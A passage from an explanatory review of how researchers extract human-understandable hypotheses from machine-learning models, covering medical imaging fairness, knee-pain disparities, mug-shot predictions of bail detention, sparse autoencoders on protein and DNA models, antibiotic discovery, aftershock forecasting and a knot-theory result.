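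Fairness corrections made at one hospital may also fail at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined this in X-rays and in images of the skin and eye. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, it found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients (MIT, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*).

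Describing even part of the signal has a practical use. Lotter reduced the racial difference in underdiagnosis without removing anything, by choosing a separate cut-off for each X-ray view. A hospital can do the same without recording anyone's race, because it knows which view its staff used.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

In knee osteoarthritis, an unexplained signal in X-rays may help patients whom the usual measure serves badly. Doctors commonly grade the disease from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and is based mainly on bony spurs and joint narrowing. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee or from damage inside it that the grade doesn't reflect.

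Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used X-rays from a study of people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. Its target was the patient's own pain score for each knee, not a radiologist's grade. To measure the racial gap, they in effect fitted

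pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for the others, and b is the difference in pain between the two groups when disease is equally severe. In a made-up example, the gap in pain is 10 points before adjusting for severity, and b is 8 after adjusting for the standard grade and 5 after adjusting for the network's score. The grade then accounts for 20% of the gap and the network's score for 50%. Pierson and colleagues found that their network accounted for more of the gap than the standard grade did, which suggests that the X-rays show painful damage that the grade leaves out.

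Nobody appears to have described that damage in words. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists already assess, so some of its advantage may come from weighting those features better than the grade does, rather than from features nobody has named.

The unnamed signal looks useful here largely because the network was trained on patients' reports of pain, which allows it to pick up features that radiologists ignore. A network trained to copy radiologists' grades would learn to ignore those features too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the work as an example of machine learning designed to remedy a health disparity, whereas most of the debate has been about algorithms that cause such disparities.

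If networks can recognise race in X-rays of the chest, neck and hand, they may also be able to recognise it in X-rays of the knee. A network trained to predict pain could then give Black patients higher scores simply because they report more pain on average. A score that only identified race would account for the entire gap without detecting any damage. Comparing a person's two knees avoids this problem, because race is the same for both. If the more painful knee tends to get the higher score even when both have the same grade, the network must be responding to something in the knee.

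## Judges' decisions predicted from mug shots

The study of knee pain found a signal in X-rays that nobody has described. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) cites that study as a case where machine learning produced a surprise but no hypothesis. The paper proposes a general procedure for describing the signal behind a prediction, and tries it on a network that predicts from mug shots which defendants a judge will jail.

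When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether the person will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. Ludwig and Mullainathan used records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a network on 22,696 arrests and tested it on 9,604 arrests of other people. The defendant stayed in jail in 23.3% of the test arrests.

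The network predicted detention from the mug shot alone with an AUC of 0.625. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. The face alone therefore accounts for 45% of the predictable signal measured by AUC and 41% measured by d, but only 27% measured by the variation in decisions each model explains. These figures don't measure how much the photograph adds to the other data, because a face also reveals sex and approximate age.

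The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions than for those in the bottom quarter. (The paper's introduction reverses the two groups.) By comparison, the rate was 10.2 points higher for men than for women.

### A prediction about the judge

The network predicts the judge's decision, not the defendant's behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that predicting that behaviour from a mug shot would be phrenology, a long-discredited field.

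Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether judges might still be using the face as a rough guide to risk. The detention rate rose by about 7 percentage points when the network's score rose by 10, and by about 6 when a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rose by 10. So if judges used the face only to judge risk, 10 points on the network's score would have to correspond to about 11 points of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to about 6. Nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, but for the overall figure to reach 11, the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network has detected errors by judges.

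Defendants' poverty could also explain the predictions. The study counts people as detained if they were still in jail after three days, including people who couldn't pay the bail the judge had set. Judges sometimes set bail high to keep someone in jail, but a poor defendant may be unable to pay even a modest sum. A network that detected signs of poverty in a photograph could then predict detention even if judges ignored faces.

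The model could also be using clothing as a shortcut. Some defendants appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits, perhaps because they were already in custody for something else. The team excluded arrests of people who were in jail at the time, which should have removed many of these photos.

### What people already knew

To test whether the network's predictions merely reflected known influences on judges, the team paid online workers to rate the mug shots for skin colour and for four traits from psychology: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers saw pairs of defendants of the same sex, race and age group, and guessed which one the judge had jailed. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and got feedback as they went, but were right only 51.4% of the time.

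These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explain 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Sex alone explains 19.5%, which reflects the fact that judges jail men more often than women. The known factors also don't account for the network's success. Without the guesses, they predict detention with an AUC of 0.586, and adding the network's score raises this to 0.633.

### Changing a face to change the prediction

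Saliency maps did little to show what else the network was using. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face.

They altered the faces instead. They trained a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into an artificial mug shot. They also trained a second network to tell these images from real mug shots, and trained the generator to fool it, which made the generated faces realistic. The team then raised or lowered a face's detention score by changing its 512 numbers in small steps and redrawing the face, much as MoPaDi shifts tissue tiles. Changing the pixels directly would also move the score, but the picture would soon stop looking like a face. In one example, a man's predicted chance of detention rises from 13% to 41% as his face morphs.

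The team first tested the method on age, where everyone knows what to look for. Participants saw pairs of faces that differed in predicted age, without being told what the difference was. After practice with feedback, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Then 54 people looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention. They started near chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. This is far below the result for age, so the images probably contained a good deal that they hadn't learned to recognise. When the team asked them to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person was. A separate group of 343 workers rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and defendants with higher ratings tended to get lower detention scores from the network.

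### Holding the first feature fixed

To find a second feature, the team needed pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. The obvious way is to adjust each step. If g is the direction that raises the detention score and h is the direction that raises predicted grooming, then

g − (g·h / h·h) h

is the part of g that leaves predicted grooming unchanged. But the team had only an inaccurate predictor of grooming for artificial faces, and its errors would build up over hundreds of steps.

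They therefore retrained the detention network on pairs of real defendants, one jailed and one released, who matched on grooming and skin colour, so that neither feature would help predict detention. Some of the new pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. But about 22% of the comments from 52 participants now described a different feature, a heavier, rounder or fuller face. The network gave heavy-faced defendants lower detention scores, and judges jailed them less often.

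Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of defendants ranked by grooming, and by 7 points when they were ranked by heaviness of face. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that both gaps exceed the 4.8 points between violent and non-violent charges. This comparison makes the facial features look more important than they are, because it leaves out the middle half of defendants for faces but includes everyone for charges. A difference of one standard deviation changes the detention rate by 2.0 points for grooming, 2.8 for heavy faces and about 2.3 for a violent charge. The effects are therefore about the same size, even though a defendant's appearance should have no bearing on the decision.

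### How much remains unnamed

| Measures | Share of variation in the network's predictions | AUC for actual detention |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.531 |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.544 |
| Both new features | 6.0% | 0.553 |
| Known factors, without people's guesses | 22.0% | 0.586 |
| New features, known factors and guesses | 27.3% | 0.601 |
| The network's prediction | 100% | 0.625 |

The two new features, grooming and heavy faces, explain 6.0% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of this overlaps with what the known factors explain, so adding grooming to the known factors and guesses explains 1.3 percentage points more, and adding heavy faces explains another 3.7. About 73% of the variation remains unexplained.

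The named measures do much better when judged by how well they predict detention. Together they recover 80% of the network's performance on the d scale, although this figure is slightly inflated because the team fitted and tested the regression on the same defendants. As with the models for colon and breast cancer, named features can come close to a network's accuracy without explaining most of its individual predictions.

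Part of what the named measures leave unexplained in the network's prediction is real signal. Adding the prediction to all of those measures raises the AUC from 0.601 to 0.637, about as much as adding an independent predictor with an AUC of 0.59 would. The unnamed part therefore predicts detention better than the two new features do together. Some of it is probably noise, though, because a 10-point rise in the network's score goes with only a 7-point rise in the detention rate. The two rises would be equal if every difference in the scores were real and correctly sized.

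Part of the 73% may also come from measuring the named features badly. Two workers' grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. Averaging about eleven ratings per photograph, as the team did in the test data, raises the reliability to roughly 0.64. With perfect ratings, grooming might explain about 4% of the variation in the predictions instead of 2.5%.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say the procedure could continue with a third feature and a fourth, but they stopped at two because they only wanted to show that it could be repeated. Each round requires pairs of defendants who match on every feature found so far, and the researchers don't know how many rounds are possible before such pairs become too hard to find.

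They also set aside 19,009 arrests and didn't analyse them until the journal had accepted the paper. By then they had lost the original network, so they trained two replacements with the same accuracy. The results held up well. In the last six months of arrests, the new features explained 6.1% of the variation in the predictions, and all the named measures together explained 25.3%. Both features also predicted actual detention at least as strongly as before, whereas most of the differences between male and female retinas shrank sharply on new photographs. The replication came from the same team and county, so it doesn't show whether judges elsewhere respond to the same features.

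The team also asked 15 people who work for a public defender's office and a legal aid society what influences judges. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. They then guessed which defendant a judge had jailed in pairs matched for sex and race. Their guesses had an AUC of 0.572 and the network's predictions 0.576, and combining the two gave 0.607. By the formula in the first section, two independent signs of that strength would give 0.604. These figures are rough because there were only 360 guesses, but they suggest that the practitioners and the network used different information. When the team asked the practitioners what they had looked for, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but nobody has fully named the features they used.

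### The Rorschach problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worry that morphed faces could work like a Rorschach test, in which what people see in an ink blot comes from them and not from the blot. A creative researcher might look at the pairs of faces and think of a good hypothesis, and nobody could tell whether it came from the network or from the researcher.

To avoid naming the differences themselves, the researchers paid strangers to describe them and had three research assistants, who didn't know the study's findings, sort the descriptions into categories. A description counted towards a category only if at least two assistants put it there. Which pairs of images the strangers had seen made little difference. StylEx, by contrast, relied on a panel of experts who discussed the pictures together, so a confident member could have influenced the others.

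Agreement between strangers doesn't by itself show that the difference in grooming is real, since many people also see a bat in the same ink blot. The ratings of real photographs are better evidence, because they probably wouldn't have tracked the network's predictions if people had only imagined the difference. But this test is fairly easy to pass, since even a very weak relationship would show up with 9,604 photographs, and all four traits from psychology passed it too. The test confirms that grooming is related to what the network uses, but grooming could still be a stand-in for something that people find harder to describe.

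The procedure also can't produce a wholly new concept, as the paper acknowledges, because somebody has to put the difference into words. "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" were ordinary descriptions before the study, and the new finding was that they are related to judges' decisions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that language models might eventually replace people in naming the features. RadDiff, the system that described differences between groups of X-rays, already uses language models for this, though it compares real images instead of morphed ones. Its poor results on hard cases suggest that replacing people won't be easy.

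### Does appearance change the decision?

A link between grooming and detention doesn't show that grooming affects judges. Well-groomed people may be richer, healthier or less likely to use drugs. The team asked workers to rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and low social status. The link remained after the team accounted for these ratings and for drug charges. But a stranger's impression of a photograph is a poor measure of whether someone can pay bail, so these checks can't rule out that money explains the link.

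The team therefore ran an experiment with 1,000 online participants, testing each feature on half of them. Participants acted as the judge and chose which of two defendants to detain. Each artificial face came with a charge and a criminal record, and the team randomly selected which face in the pair looked better groomed or heavier. This design removes money from the decision, along with how confidently defendants behave and how well they speak, both of which could be related to their appearance in a real court.

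Grooming changed the participants' choices by 1.3 percentage points (p = 0.055) and heavy faces changed them by 1.9 points (p < 0.01). According to the main text, participants more often detained the less groomed or less heavy-faced defendant. A sentence in the appendix says the opposite, probably by mistake.

These effects are small given how much the faces differed. The faces in a pair differed on average by 3.7 standard deviations in grooming or 4.4 in heaviness. In the court data, differences that large would correspond to gaps in the detention rate of about 7 points for grooming and 12 for heaviness. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because choosing between two defendants is a different task from deciding about one. Even so, either judges react to faces much more strongly than online participants do, or most of the link in the court data comes from something other than the face.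 The experiment can't establish which is true. Making a face look better groomed or heavier also changed other things about it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only an experiment in real courts could settle the question. They suggest, for example, helping some defendants with grooming before their hearing. They also suggest varying the size of the screen on which a judge sees a defendant who appears by video, since a judge who reacts to faces should react less when the face is harder to see.

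## Biomarkers and antibiotics found by looking inside biological models

Ludwig and Mullainathan could ask strangers what differed between two mug shots because anyone can compare faces. This method doesn't work for molecules such as proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the twenty standard kinds. People shown one string morphed into another wouldn't recognise anything. Researchers therefore often look for the signal in the model's internal activity instead of its input.

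### Splitting a model's activity into parts

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked inside ESM-2, a protein language model. ESM-2 was trained to predict hidden amino acids in millions of natural proteins, without any information about what the proteins do. Its smallest version has six layers, and each layer represents every amino acid and its surroundings with 320 numbers.

Individually, those numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A network can store far more than 320 concepts in 320 numbers if each concept has its own pattern of values across all of them, which researchers call superposition. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts apply at once.

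A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of numbers x and rebuilds it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern that belongs to part i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that part is, which is zero or more. Simon and Zou used 10,240 parts, 32 times as many as there were numbers to rebuild. The autoencoder for heartbeats squeezed its input into a short list, but this one has so much room that it could copy x without finding any structure. Training therefore minimises, in essence,

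‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures the error in x̂, the reconstruction of x. The second penalizes activity, which favors explaining x with a few parts that fit well. A larger λ leaves fewer parts active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The parts come without labels. To find some, Simon and Zou took 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked things such as binding sites and functional regions on individual proteins. For each part and each concept they calculated two figures. Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the part that lie inside the concept's regions. Recall is the share of those regions in which the part becomes active at least once. They combined the two as

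F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and counted a match if F1 exceeded 0.5 in each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

This test is generous because recall counts regions rather than amino acids. One part responds to only two positions in a region, hundreds of amino acids long, that is typical of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. Its recall and F1 are both 1, but if recall counted amino acids, they would be 0.011 and about 0.02. The higher score seems fair because the part does single out these enzymes, but the label is much broader than whatever the part responds to. An F1 of 0.5 is also a low threshold, since a part can reach it by responding in two thirds of a concept's regions, even if 60% of the amino acids that activate it lie outside the concept.

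### How many parts match known biology

| | Most matches in one layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the autoencoder | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| ESM-2's own numbers | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Parts, after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou compare 2,548 autoencoder features that match known biological concepts with 46 ESM-2 neurons that do. These counts exaggerate the difference because the autoencoder has far more features than ESM-2 has neurons; the shares that match are 25% and 14%. The rise in the number of concepts matched, from 15 to 143, is better evidence that the autoencoder separates concepts that ESM-2's neurons mix together.

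The shuffled model serves as a control, like the random-weights test for saliency maps. Its autoencoder still produced hundreds of parts that each responded to one kind of amino acid, but the amino acids are already in the input. None of its parts matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches found in the unshuffled model reflect what ESM-2 learned.

Simon and Zou also checked that the model uses some of the parts. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three parts respond to this pattern. When the researchers increased the activity of these parts at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Parts that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the altered position. This is good evidence that the three parts affect the model's predictions, although the pattern is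 one of the simplest in biology.

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features match any Swiss-Prot concept. Any new biology would be among the rest, which have no label.

### Following up the parts without labels

Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe parts that the Swiss-Prot labels did not cover. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen parts, they gave Claude database entries for proteins that activated the part to different degrees. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the part. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72, and the predictions were about as accurate for parts that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for the rest.

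So a typical description accounts for about half of the variation. But the test concerns each protein's peak activity, which a language model could often predict by identifying the protein's family, without any information about what the part responds to within the protein.

The cases that Simon and Zou present turned out to be mostly known biology. One part responds to a coil-like shape built from repeats of six amino acids, which biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Another part, which responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box, became active on a protein that seemed to lack the label for it. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has the pattern. The same happened with a part that responds to a family of protein-cutting enzymes.

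The most interesting lead came from a part of the model that responds to bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Swiss-Prot marks binding sites in one of these enzymes, right beside the amino acids that activate this part. Simon and Zou suggest that the enzymes without marked sites have binding sites in the same places, but say this still needs validation.

Reviewers on PREreview, a website for public reviews of preprints, asked whether the autoencoder was necessary for finding the missing labels. Biologists usually fill such gaps with BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences whose labels they can copy. The reviewers think BLAST would probably find the same Nudix box in proteins of this kind. If it does, the feature shows only that ESM-2 encodes something biologists could have looked up. The follow-up therefore corrected a database and proposed some binding sites, but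 it didn't confirm a new concept.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, an autoencoder led to a more surprising signal. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease, had built a model called Pleiades and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, investigated how the model did this and published the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

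Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Each piece has a sequence and often methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Its length is also informative, because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools and enzymes tend to cut it between spools. The DNA wound around the core of a spool is 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) long, and a typical piece has 167 because it includes some of the DNA that links one spool to the next.

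Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a letter of DNA or a methyl group. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of it, using more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The classifier summarizes the fragments from each chosen region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one for each person.

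Goodfire first used simple models to predict a fragment's properties from Pleiades' last layer, and they predicted methylation and length accurately but position in the genome less well. These tests showed what information the layer contains but not what the classifier uses, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activity into parts. It then estimated how much a slight change in each part's activity would change the classifier's prediction. Nine parts accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

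They also found that the last layer arranges fragments by length along a U-shaped curve. They interpreted the curve's bends as signs that the model treats certain lengths specially, but the write-up is inconsistent. One passage describes the curve as straightest near 167 base pairs, while another lists 167 among the peaks in curvature.

### A classifier built on length

Next, Goodfire tested whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 measurements per person. It ranked the regions within each person, so a change that affected every region equally would make no difference. It then ran the selection on 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 measurements selected in at least 90.

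With so many candidates and so few patients, the training results mean little. If none of the 2,478 measurements were related to Alzheimer's, about nine would still show an effect size of 0.67 or more in 81 people by chance. Resampling the same 81 people doesn't remove such flukes. The evidence rests on the test group, 25 people from another study, OPTIMA:

| Measurements in the classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
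|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Length seems to have some predictive value, but its true AUC could be almost anywhere from barely useful to excellent. Goodfire also claims that length generalises better than the older kinds of measurement. The 0.23 gap in AUC between length and methylation is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. Both results come from the same people, so a paired comparison could give stronger evidence for or against the claim.

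The test was partly independent. The OPTIMA participants differed from the training group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them and possibly in how staff had handled their samples, so a quirk of the first study is less likely to explain the result. But OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, and the companies ran the test themselves. Sample handling matters because white blood cells that burst in a stored tube release long pieces of DNA, and ranking the regions would remove only the part of that effect that all regions share. Goodfire acknowledges that length may reflect a confounder instead of the disease.

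The final classifier had an AUC of 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. But the result would be the same if the signal didn't carry over to new data, so testing on another group of Alzheimer's patients would be more informative.

No outside team appears to have published such a test. Goodfire's customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, says that the biomarkers are still being validated experimentally and that a publication will follow. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that Pleiades had an 89% "success rate" in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% with protein markers added, but these figures are for the whole model, not for fragment length. AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*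 reports that Prima Mente also shared first place in a competition for AI agents in Alzheimer's research. The judges assessed the finalists' scientific rigour and promise, but didn't test the fragment signal.

Scientists can at least describe fragment length exactly, and any laboratory that sequences blood DNA can measure it. Cancer researchers already use it for early detection. The autoencoder contributed a reason to try it in Alzheimer's before thousands of other candidates, and Goodfire itself presents the method as a way of sorting hypotheses.

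### Substructures that kill bacteria

Felix Wong and colleagues at MIT also used explanations of a model's predictions to decide what to test, but they could check the predictions in the laboratory. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises their work. They trained a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The network starts with a few numbers describing each atom and repeatedly updates them using the numbers for neighbouring atoms. It then combines the numbers for all the atoms to predict whether the molecule will stop bacteria from growing.

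Wong and colleagues applied the network to more than 12 million compounds and looked for the substructures behind its predictions that a compound would act against bacteria without harming human cells. A computer can find such a substructure by removing atoms from a promising molecule while the remaining piece still scores high. Several promising molecules that share a piece may form a class, and chemists can test whether its members work.

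One class of compounds was active against *Staphylococcus aureus* and other Gram-positive bacteria, in the laboratory and in animals. In MIT News' *Using AI, MIT researchers identify antibiotic candidates*, Wong says the team has "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy. The team has passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that plans to study the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

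This evidence is stronger than the evidence for fragment length because the compounds affect bacteria whether or not anyone has understood the network correctly. But it shows less about the network. A substructure identifies the piece of the molecule that raised the score, but not why that piece harms bacteria, so it can't provide the explanation in terms of energy. The method would also work poorly for a property of the whole molecule, such as how easily it dissolves in fat.

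Chemistry's notation gives it a great advantage over the other fields. Chemists can draw any arrangement of atoms, named or not, so a substructure nobody has considered before is as easy to write down as a familiar one. The labels for parts of a protein model, by contrast, come from a fixed list.

### Concepts that are not in the database

The main weakness of the autoencoder work is that parts get names by matching something biologists have already recorded, so a new concept can appear only as a part that matches nothing. Simon and Zou's procedure strengthens this bias slightly. They trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose parts best matched Swiss-Prot, although another might have isolated unfamiliar patterns better. Goodfire was lucky that its nine parts tracked length, which the team could already measure. If they had tracked a property that nobody had thought to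 calculate, they would have remained unlabelled.

A learned feature that matches no known biology may be a real pattern that nobody has documented, or it may be a spurious one caused by imbalances in the training data, such as how often the DNA letters G and C occur. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models that predict the effects of genetic variants.

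An unlabelled part can also be a fragment of something familiar. The blog post *Weird features in protein LLMs* describes a model in which the alpha helix, a spiral found in most proteins, appears as a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids, or about two turns. An autoencoder splits this pattern between several parts, so someone would have to find all of them to recognise the helix.

One reply is that the databases are small, so we should expect a large unmatched remainder even if most of it is real. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, which describes the same method, therefore search for such patterns without using labels. They add a term to the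 autoencoder's training that encourages neighbouring amino acids to activate the same parts of the autoencoder. Instead of a list of known patterns, the method relies on the much weaker assumption that a pattern occupies a continuous stretch of the protein.

Researchers can also measure how much a prediction depends on unnamed features. *PLM-eXplain* makes this possible by dividing a protein model's numbers into a section that encodes properties chosen by people and a compressed section for everything else. Testing how far a prediction depends on the second section would show whether much is left to name, though it wouldn't identify the features.

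Researchers can also test parts against experiments instead of labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examined mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation silenced a labelled part at more positions, even though the autoencoder had never trained on those measurements. The same test should work for unlabelled parts. If silencing one reliably went with a damaged protein, that part would probably reflect something real, and biologists would have a reason to work out what it was.

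Larger models will make this more pressing. A revised version of *InterPLM* reports substantially more recognisable concepts in a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights than in the original one with 8 million. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to a version with 3 billion weights, whose output is used by a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. A predicted shape could make it easier to see what changing a part does.

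The most concrete candidates come from a September 2026 study of nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are useful as drugs partly because they tolerate heat. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes parts of a protein language model that became active on nanobodies with high melting temperatures. These parts responded to features already known to be stabilising, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, and to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising before. Experts still had to interpret each part by hand, but a laboratory can test the candidates directly by swapping one amino acid and measuring whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature.

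## Aftershocks, knots and orbits

The nanobody researchers still had to interpret each part of their model by hand. Researchers studying where aftershocks fall, a property of knots, and the orbits of planets hoped to end up with a formula, which anyone can apply and test without the network. For orbits, the right formula has been known since Newton.

### Predicting aftershocks

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock. Seismologists often use this change to predict aftershocks, and their standard measure is Coulomb stress. Coulomb stress rises at a fault when the change pushes the two sides past each other harder or clamps them together less tightly.

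In 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues divided the area around each earthquake into cells and trained a neural network to predict, from the stress change in each cell, whether at least one aftershock would happen there. The network had six hidden layers of 50 nodes each, according to the review *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), and 13,451 adjustable parameters. On 57 earthquakes that it hadn't trained on, its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress.

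The team then found that a few simple measures of stress explained most of the network's result. One was the von Mises yield criterion, which engineers use to predict when metal will bend permanently. The network therefore seemed to have learned a feature that engineers had already named.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that most of the same researchers had tested these measures in 2017 and got an AUC of about 0.85 without a deep network. Mignan and Broccardo put one such measure, x, into a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single node:

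P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁ log₁₀ x))

They also tried a regression without any stress calculation, using only the cell's distance from the rupture and the average distance the fault slipped.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress | – | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One measure of stress | 2 | 0.85 |
| Distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The regression ranks the cells in the same order as x itself, so x alone gives the same AUC. The two adjustable numbers only turn x into a probability.

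The last model is simpler than it looks, too. With distance r and slip d in metres, the fitted formula is

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10.18 + 2.32 log₁₀ r − 1.16 log₁₀ d))

The coefficient for distance is exactly twice the one for slip, so the prediction depends only on d/r². Each earthquake has a single slip value, so within one earthquake the model ranks cells only by their distance from the rupture.

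None of these models is precise. Of the cells the network rated above 50%, only 5.4% had an aftershock, and the simple models did no better. The 50% isn't a real probability, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks.

### What the simple model says about the network

Mignan and Broccardo conclude that the network provides no new insight into predicting or understanding aftershocks. They are right that it didn't find a better predictor. But it had all the components of the stress change and still did no better than a single measure, which suggests that those inputs contain little else of use. The simple model alone couldn't have shown this. They also note that accuracy seems to level off at an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, and that nobody measures the stress directly. Seismologists calculate it from uncertain assumptions about the rock and the slip, which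 limits any model based on it.

It is less clear what the network was using. Mignan and Broccardo describe its twelve inputs as the absolute values of the six stress components and the negatives of those values. The von Mises criterion depends on differences between some of the components, which can't be calculated without their signs, so the network could only have approximated it. It could have calculated another of the simple measures exactly, the sum of the absolute values. All these measures also tend to fall with distance from the rupture, so the network may in effect have been estimating distance. As with the cancer models, matching AUCs can't settle this, but it could help to compare the predictions in cells where distance and stress would lead to different forecasts.

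### From a network to a theorem about knots

The aftershock researchers already had their formula. In knot theory, a network helped mathematicians find a new one.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone moves the loop without cutting it. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its volume and certain lengths are geometric invariants. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. The two kinds come from quite different branches of mathematics.

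Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between a knot's geometric invariants and its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen of these invariants, using data on some 2.7 million knots. It was right for 78% of knots outside the training set, compared with a baseline of 25%. It was never off by more than 2, which is the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even.

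To find out which inputs mattered, the team calculated a saliency score for each:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all knots

Here L is the network's error and xᵢ is one input, so the score measures how much the error changes when that input changes slightly. Saliency maps use the same idea, but it works much better here because a highlighted invariant is already a defined quantity. Three inputs stood out, and a new network trained on those three alone was about as accurate as the first.

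The three numbers describe the shape of a tube around the knot. In hyperbolic geometry the surface of this tube is flat, so cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around the tube. Because μ can lean, describing it takes two numbers, which mathematicians combine into one complex number whose real part measures the lean.

The mathematicians then worked out how to combine the three into one quantity, which they called the natural slope:

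slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

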